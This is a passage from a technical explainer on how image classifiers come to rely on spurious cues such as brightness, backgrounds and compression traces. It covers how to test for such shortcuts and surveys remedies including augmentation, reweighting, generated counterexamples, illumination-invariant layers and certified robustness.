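Adversarially trained networks are less accurate, which could exaggerate such differences. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each network's accuracy on two other datasets by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, whose images are artificially damaged but keep their usual backgrounds, this ratio was about the same for all networks. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in people's homes from unusual angles, it was lower for the adversarially trained ones. Overall, there is strong evidence that L2 training increases reliance on backgrounds, but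 the evidence for L-infinity training is mixed.

In another experiment, closer to brightness, the team slightly raised all the values in one colour channel of CIFAR-10 images. Most images from five classes got more red, and most from the other five got more green. The team trained ResNet18 networks with links of different strengths between colour and class, and tested each on images with the same link as its training set. Networks trained with a stronger link were more accurate, both with and without an attack. The gap in accuracy between the strongest and weakest links was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. A spurious correlation can therefore make a classifier more robust, probably because a small-norm attack can't easily erase a tint that covers the whole picture.

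This benefit lasts only while the tints stay correlated with the classes. Someone with a coloured lamp could swap the tints, and the same cue would then mislead the classifier. Moayeri and colleagues also call the example contrived, and note that the spurious features they tested may differ from those that earlier papers used to explain adversarial examples. Backgrounds and tints are visible and mostly robust, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' claim concerns non-robust features, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

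A follow-up identified conditions under which adversarial changes reduce reliance on a spurious feature. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) trained a linear classifier on a core feature and a spurious one, used it to attack the training data, and then trained a second classifier on the attacked data. They varied the strength of the spurious correlation and the separability of each feature, which is the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within each class.

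When the correlation was severe and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature, both L2 and L-infinity changes lowered accuracy on test data without the correlation. L-infinity changes could raise accuracy when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. Standard adversarial training followed the same pattern. All these tests used simulated data, because separability is hard to measure in real images. With a strong correlation between label and brightness, these changes would probably lower accuracy, since brightness is often much easier to extract than shape.

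### What would settle the disagreement

Supporters of the wider claim can reply that every non-robust feature is spurious, because people don't use it. Bell and Wang found that some papers define the term this way, and on that definition the experiment with mislabelled images strongly supports the claim. But the definition also makes the claim less useful, because more careful data collection might do little to stop attacks. Balancing light, cameras and compression across the classes would remove some non-robust features but leave others, such as the texture of fur.

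The same dataset yields a vulnerable network under ordinary training and a much more resistant one under adversarial training. Opponents can argue that the data therefore can't be the whole cause, but the training method influences which of the data's features a network uses, which weakens this objection. A cause in the data is harder to reconcile with the flaws Nakkiran describes, or with Madan and colleagues' finding that a network's robustness depended on its initial weights.

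If a "spurious" property is one that plays no part in making the label correct, the claim depends on how many non-robust features are core, which none of these experiments measured. Madan and colleagues' rendered images would allow a direct test, because their labels are unrelated to material, background, lighting or camera position. One could attack a network trained on these images, label each altered image with the attacker's target, train a new network on the altered images, and test it on clean renderings. Guessing among the 11 categories would score about 9 per cent. A much higher score would mean that the shapes of objects alone can produce non-robust features. A score near 9 per cent would suggest that the non-robust features of ordinary photographs come largely from the correlations that the rendering removed.

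## Finding and removing a dependence on brightness

A classifier has a brightness shortcut only if brightness predicts the labels in the training data, the network's activations contain information about brightness, and that information affects the network's answers. Each condition can hold without the next, so each needs its own test.

Stojnić and colleagues found that JPEG compression was only weakly linked to the labels in ImageNet-1k and hardly interfered with a ResNet50's recognition of objects. Yet a linear classifier could identify which of six compression levels an image had from the network's features 37.3 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent by guessing. Testing only what the network encodes would therefore have overstated the problem. To test for brightness in a similar way, one could sort photographs into bands from dark to bright and train a linear classifier to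 predict the band from the network's last hidden layer.

### Testing for a brightness shortcut

The simplest test doesn't use a neural network. A developer reduces every photograph to its mean pixel value, trains a small classifier on that one number, and scores it on photographs set aside beforehand. On the dog and cat photographs from the earlier example, it would score about 80 per cent. A score near chance shows that mean brightness is of little use as a shortcut. The test doesn't measure contrast, tint or shadows, which need their own detectors, like those that Zhang and colleagues trained for X-rays.

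The small classifier should use several brightness bands instead of one threshold, because a class may be common at medium brightness and rare at both extremes. The developer should compute each image's mean brightness after the network's usual preprocessing. If that preprocessing standardises each image, it sets every mean to zero and removes the cue.

The next test measures the network's accuracy separately for each combination of class and brightness. Suppose a network correctly labels 98 per cent of bright photographs of dogs and dim photographs of cats, but only 60 per cent of dim photographs of dogs and bright photographs of cats. With 400 photographs in each of the first two groups and 100 in each of the others, its overall accuracy is 90.4 per cent, which makes the weakness easy to miss. The plain average over the four groups is 79 per cent.

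If a network is less accurate on dim photographs of dogs but more accurate on dim photographs of cats, it may be using brightness as a shortcut. If dim photographs were just harder to classify, accuracy would fall for both classes. But dim and bright photographs may also differ in other ways. Most dim photographs come from living rooms, so the network may be using sofas, rather than brightness, to identify cats.

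Prediction curves avoid this problem because only the brightness of the scene changes. The developer multiplies the pixel values of one photograph by a series of factors, say from 0.25 to 2, and records the score of every class at each step. Jain and colleagues published related curves for their brightness masks, using 23 strengths from strong darkening to strong brightening. Accuracy fell towards both extremes, and the curve for a given mask and dataset had a similar shape for every network they tested.

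Those curves combine all classes, so they can't identify a shortcut. If the classifier relied on brightness, darkening the images would reduce accuracy on the bright classes, and brightening them would reduce it on the dark classes, so overall accuracy would fall in both directions. The same would happen if extreme light merely destroyed detail. Separate curves for each class are more informative, because if the classifier uses darkness as evidence for "cat", the share of "cat" answers should rise as the images get darker, for photos of dogs as well as cats. It also helps to record how many pixels clip at each step, since clipping destroys detail.

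### The test of direction

When darkening images causes errors, the classes that the classifier wrongly predicts help to show whether it relies on brightness or has lost detail it needs. If it relies on brightness, the errors should shift towards classes whose training images were darker. If it has lost detail, the errors should be scattered across classes or go to classes that look similar without that detail.

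Suppose the training photographs of horses had a mean brightness of 150, those of dogs 120 and those of cats 90. The developer picks 100 photographs of each class that a classifier labels correctly, halves their brightness, and counts how many it then mislabels. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Error after halving the light | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Horse labelled "dog" | 10 | 9 |
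| Horse labelled "cat" | 20 | 9 |
| Dog labelled "cat" | 23 | 10 |
| Dog labelled "horse" | 1 | 8 |
| Cat labelled "horse" | 1 | 9 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 57 | 57 |

Both classifiers still get 81 per cent of the 300 photographs right, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. The first three rows are errors towards a darker class. They make up 53 of classifier A's 57 errors (93 per cent) but only 28 of classifier B's 57 (49 per cent). Classifier A probably uses darkness as evidence, while classifier B has probably lost details that it needs.

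A network's biases may favour one class for very dark pictures. If that class also happened to be dark in training, the errors would look like the result of a shortcut. Brightening the pictures is one check, because a shortcut should then send errors towards the brighter classes. A stronger check is to retrain the same network on data with balanced brightness, which should remove the preference for darker classes.

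The test shows that a network uses darkness, but not whether darkness is spurious. If most of the cats in the training set were black, their images would be dark partly because of the cats themselves.

The closest published tests concern cues other than brightness. DeGrave and colleagues swapped side markers between X-rays, and Stojnić and colleagues matched JPEG settings to either the right or the wrong classes.

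### Features that trigger a class by themselves

To use these tests, a developer must already suspect brightness. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that nobody had named in advance. They call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers a class without the object being present. For example, several networks label a picture of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when it contains no hummingbird.

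Their search starts from an adversarially trained ResNet50, whose last hidden layer turns each image into 2,048 numbers. Multiplying these numbers by the weights for one class gives 2,048 contributions to that class's logit. The team then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the contributions from all training images of the class. This splits the logit into parts:

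logit = α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈ + constant

Each α is the contribution of one component, and a component often corresponds to a subgroup of the training images. For "hummingbird", the second component responded to feeders, which were visible in about 15 per cent of the training photographs.

To see what a component responds to, the team started with a plain grey image and altered it, within a cap, to raise that component's α as far as possible. They did this for the 128 components with the most variance in each class and kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person then examined each generated image, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps of the regions responsible. The person marked the component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed an object that didn't belong to the class, the training images consistently showed the same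 object, and the heatmaps mostly fell outside the class object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person then checked the results, leaving 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

The best evidence that these features matter comes from real photographs. The team ranked the 9 million pictures in the public OpenImages collection by α and looked for ones that showed the feature without the object. Four networks labelled graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus "koala" and jets of water "fireboat". They also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees. Since three of the four networks had no adversarial training, the features aren't peculiar to the network used in the search.

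The team built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from 100 of the features, with 75 such photographs for each. The score is an AUC, the probability that a network assigns a higher "hummingbird" probability to a photograph of a hummingbird than to one of a feeder without a hummingbird. A network that ignored the feeder should score close to 1. The set includes only photographs that at least two of the four networks had misclassified, so the scores compare networks on difficult cases and don't measure how often they fail on ordinary ones.

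Their remedy, SpuFix, removes the positive contributions of the spurious components:

new logit = old logit − sum of max(α, 0) over the spurious components

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of an empty feeder a logit of 9 for "hummingbird", 5 of which comes from the feeder component, and a logit of 6 for the runner-up class. SpuFix subtracts the 5, leaving 4, so the classifier picks the runner-up instead. To apply SpuFix to another network, the team looked for the direction in that network's features that varied most closely with α over the training images of the class. SpuFix requires no retraining or new labels.

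| Network | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0 | 85.9 |

The improvement is large in the network that the team used to find the features and much smaller in the others. Some of the loss in accuracy may be desirable. In classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", the cropped test image often doesn't show the object, so the original network could classify the image correctly only by using the object's surroundings.

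This search would probably miss brightness, because the person looks for an object. The cap on the generated images, an L2 norm of 30, also allows only a faint uniform change. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it permits a shift of 30/√150,528, or about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale. Nobody would take a slightly paler grey square for a spurious feature. A developer could instead check whether any component's α rises and falls with mean brightness, and suppress that component in the same way, though Neuhaus and colleagues did not test this.

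### Why heatmaps can miss brightness

A heatmap shows which parts of a picture contributed most to a prediction. This works well for detecting reliance on a feeder or a watermark, which has a location in the picture, but mean brightness is a property of the whole picture. If a classifier computes 0.1 × (B − 120), where B is the mean of n pixel values, changing any pixel by one level changes the score by 0.1/n. A map of this sensitivity therefore has the same value everywhere and looks blank.

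Other heatmaps show each pixel's contribution to the score, which here is 0.1 × (x − 120)/n for a pixel of value x. These heatmaps highlight the brightest pixels. In a photograph of a white dog on a dark sofa, they highlight the dog, and a developer could easily conclude that the classifier recognises dogs.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues note in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) that such methods can miss a dependence on an image's colour profile and can't highlight the absence of a feature. Both problems apply to darkness. Changing the brightness and recording the new prediction tests for the dependence more directly, because the cue doesn't need to have a location.

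### Balancing and varying the training photographs

The most direct remedy is to photograph every class in the same range of light. In the dog and cat example, the developer could take 300 more photographs of dim dogs and 300 of bright cats, so that each group has 400. Discarding photographs until each group has 100 would also work but leave only 400 of the original 1,000.

Balancing can improve recognition as well as reduce the dependence on a cue. Stojnić and colleagues compared three sets of web images, and models trained on the set with the weakest link between camera settings and topics recognized objects best. All three sets were the same size, so the comparison doesn't measure how much discarding data to balance a set would harm recognition. Balancing removes only the links that the developer has measured.

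Augmentation takes less work. The training program changes the brightness of each photograph at random, regardless of its label, which weakens the link between brightness and label but does not remove it. Suppose the mean brightness is 150 for dogs and 90 for cats, and each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 36 levels. A threshold at 120 then classifies 80 per cent of the photographs correctly. Adding a random offset with a standard deviation of 50 levels widens both curves to √(36² + 50²), or about 62 levels, and the same threshold classifies only 69 per cent correctly. The animals' shapes remain as informative as before, except where clipping removes detail.

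Lengyel and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on daytime photographs of ten kinds of object. Augmenting the photographs with random changes of brightness, contrast, hue and saturation raised its accuracy on night photographs from 36.0 to 48.3 per cent, and its daytime accuracy from 79.0 to 80.4 per cent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a more elaborate form of augmentation, in which a second network learns to turn dark photographs into realistic bright ones. Traffic sign classifiers trained this way on dark images did 10 to 20 per cent better on bright images than ordinary classifiers. The second network needs both dark and bright photographs to learn the difference.

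Augmentation can also reduce the dependence on fainter traces. Stojnić and colleagues added colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale to a training recipe that already used augmentation. They also tested a remedy for networks that are already trained. It adds one linear layer after the network's output and trains it against a linear classifier. First the classifier learns to identify the JPEG setting, then the new layer learns to make the classifier's predictions uninformative while keeping the features close to the originals. These two steps repeat ten times.

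The table shows how far each trace interfered with recognition in a ResNet50, in percentage points, and the network's accuracy in per cent.

| Remedy | JPEG | Resizing | Type of camera | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Extra augmentation | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Added layer | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

Together, the remedies removed most of the interference but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The extra augmentation also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent, but raised it on ImageNet-C only from 44.2 to 45.0 per cent. The added layer helped most with networks that had been very sensitive to the traces and sometimes harmed less sensitive ones. Stojnić and colleagues did not measure sensitivity to brightness, though the added layer could in principle reduce it if the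 opponent were trained to identify brightness bands.

### Reweighting groups and generating counterexamples

A developer who can't collect more photographs can give the rare ones more weight. Counting each dim dog and bright cat four times would give each of the four groups in the example a total weight of 400, so brightness would no longer predict the label. A related method, GroupDRO, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the worst results. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues used to show that networks had already learned core features, takes less computation because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged. To use these methods, the developer needs to know which group each photograph belongs to. A program can calculate mean brightness, but for most other cues somebody has to label the images.

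Reweighting doesn't add variety to the training set. If the set contains only five dim images of dogs, the network trains on the same five whatever their weight, and a large network can memorise them. If it contains none, there are no such images to upweight.

Bender and colleagues generate the missing images instead. A generator alters a training photograph until the classifier changes its answer. A "teacher" then decides whether the object has changed. If the generator has only darkened the background and the animal is still a dog, the altered picture joins the training set with the label "dog". The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. The altered pictures also help with diagnosis, because they show which changes were enough to alter the classifier's answer.

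One of their datasets comes close to testing a brightness shortcut. Each image shows a square on a plain background. The square's brightness determines the label, but in training the background's brightness almost always matches it. The table compares methods on this dataset and two others: photographs of blond and non-blond people, where hair colour is linked to gender, and tissue slides, where cancer is linked to the hospital. Each training set has 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96. The figures are average accuracies over the four groups, in per cent.

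| Method | Squares | Hair colour | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 |
| GroupDRO | 61.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1 | 77.5 | 71.9 |
| Penalty on a known spurious cue (RR-ClArC) | 78.6 | 74.5 | 81.3 |
| Generated counterexamples | 94.5 | 79.1 | 78.7 |

On the squares, last-layer retraining barely improved on ordinary training, which performed close to chance. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures to the small number of images that conflict with the cue. The earlier layers may also have learned too little about the square for a new final layer to use, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

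The 94.5 per cent result depends on a very good teacher. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network that had trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. In a test on the squares with a weaker correlation of 0.6, human teachers also improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. The competing methods had an advantage too, because they received perfect group labels.

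The choice of generator matters just as much. With two alternative generators, the score on the squares stayed at 51.1 per cent, and with a third it reached 88.1 per cent. The method is therefore more demanding than reweighting, since it needs a suitable image generator, a teacher and repeated training, but it can still work when every training image follows the spurious correlation.

### Building in resistance to changes of light

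Lengyel and colleagues took a different approach with CIConv, the first layer mentioned earlier that divides each edge by the local intensity. For a matte surface under even illumination e, the light reaching the camera is E = e × R, where R is the reflectance, so the division cancels the illumination:

(change in E)/E = (e × change in R)/(e × R) = (change in R)/R

The most successful version of CIConv, called W, applies this division to intensity and to two measures of colour. It combines the results into a single edge map, then takes the logarithm of the map and standardises it. Training sets how coarse the edges are, since fine edges preserve detail but are more sensitive to noise.

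With colour and brightness augmentation, W raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on night photographs from 48.3 to 59.7 per cent, and on daytime photographs from 80.4 to 81.5 per cent. Without augmentation, the network with W scored 53.6 per cent at night, still more than the ordinary network scored with augmentation. Standardising the images without computing edges did not help (night accuracy was about 42 per cent); real night scenes differ from day scenes by more than one offset and gain.

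Making CIConv invariant to more did not improve its accuracy. Three other versions also ignore the edges of shading, but they scored only between 50.5 and 53.4 per cent at night. They miss edges between weakly coloured surfaces and amplify noise in dark areas. W's edge map also discards useful colour information, and supplying the original image alongside the map made results worse. The physical model assumes matte surfaces and a single, even light source. All these tests concern a shift from day to night, so they don't measure how well W removes a learned link between light and label.

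Training on attacked images requires no physical model. Jain and colleagues altered 80 per cent of their training images with brightness masks and reported no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. After this training, VGG16 kept about 95 per cent of its original CIFAR-10 accuracy under the striped mask, compared with about 34 per cent before. It kept only about 53 per cent under a mask that they had left out of training, which blackens the centre of the image. This difference may be due partly to the missing training examples and partly to how little of the object remains visible. The masks were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the network would withstand an attacker who searches for new light patterns.

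### Guarantees for brightness and contrast

A classifier that survives a set of attacks may still fail on changes that weren't tested. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses randomised smoothing to guarantee that small enough changes in brightness won't alter the answer. The program makes many copies of an image, changes the brightness of each by a random amount, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. If somebody brightens the original slightly, the new set of random copies overlaps so heavily with the old one that the most common answer can't change.

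Suppose the random offsets follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. Let p be the probability of the most common answer and q that of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every offset b that satisfies

|b| < (τ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With τ = 0.4, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this gives 0.2 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.51, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. In practice, the program estimates p from 100,000 random copies and uses a cautious lower bound, which leaves a 0.1 per cent risk of error for each image. A longer formula covers offset and contrast together.

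The table gives results for 500 images from each dataset. "Guaranteed" is the percentage of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. The other column gives the accuracy of an ordinary network under an attack that searches for the worst change.

| Dataset and allowed change | Guaranteed | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40% | 87.0 | 42.6 |
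| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.4 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet, brightness ±40% | 70.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet, brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4 | 0.0 |

Smoothing lowers accuracy only slightly when there is no attack. For brightness on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier scored 72.2 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for the ordinary network. The computing time is a bigger drawback, since certifying one ImageNet picture usually took between 200 and 2,000 seconds on the team's hardware.

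The guarantee covers changes in brightness and contrast only if no pixel values are clipped. An offset of 40 per cent raises any pixel value above 153 past the limit of 255, and an ordinary image file would clip it. The guarantee also doesn't cover uneven light or shadows. More recent work, such as *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026), certifies changes of colour, style, texture and background that it models with text prompts. These certificates are useful only to the extent that the prompt matches the real change.

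### When brightness carries meaning

The main objection to invariance is that it removes brightness even where brightness is evidence for the label. In the dataset of squares, each image contains only two pixel values and all the squares are the same size, so standardising preserves only whether the square is lighter or darker than its background. A pale square on white and a dark square on mid-grey become the same picture, although their labels differ. A network given standardised images therefore couldn't solve the task, whereas the one trained on counterexamples scored 94.5 per cent by using the square's brightness and ignoring the background's.

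The same can happen in medicine. On evenly coloured skin, a light brown mole and a nearly black one of the same size would look almost identical after standardisation, yet the darkness of the pigment may matter for the diagnosis. When brightness is partly a core feature, breaking its spurious link with the label through balanced collection, reweighting or counterexamples is safer than making the network insensitive to it. Augmentation lies between these options. A developer can limit the random changes to a range that leaves the correct label unchanged. For "night street", that range would be narrow.

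Another objection is that a network that can no longer use one shortcut may come to rely on another. The theory of gradient starvation makes this plausible, since removing a dominant cue restores the training signal for the cues it had suppressed, including other spurious ones. Stojnić and colleagues cite *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), in which Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that mitigating one kind of bias amplified others.

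But in their own results, the added layer also reduced interference from resizing (from 4.2 to 2.3 points) and from the type of camera (from 3.5 to 2.3 points), even though it was trained only against JPEG settings. Bender and colleagues likewise found that counterexamples improved classifiers even when no spurious correlation had been deliberately added to the training data. They infer that the method had corrected a reliance on other, unknown cues.

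Both findings may be right, but for different cues. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave faint patterns in the pixels, so a layer that suppresses one pattern may suppress the others. A background and a watermark have less in common, and a network that can no longer use one can still use the other. Brightness is a low-level property like compression, but it often accompanies visible cues such as sky, snow or a living room. A developer who removes a brightness shortcut should therefore repeat the group tests for background, colour and contrast, because the network may still rely on a cue that accompanies brightness, such as a sofa in dimly lit photos.
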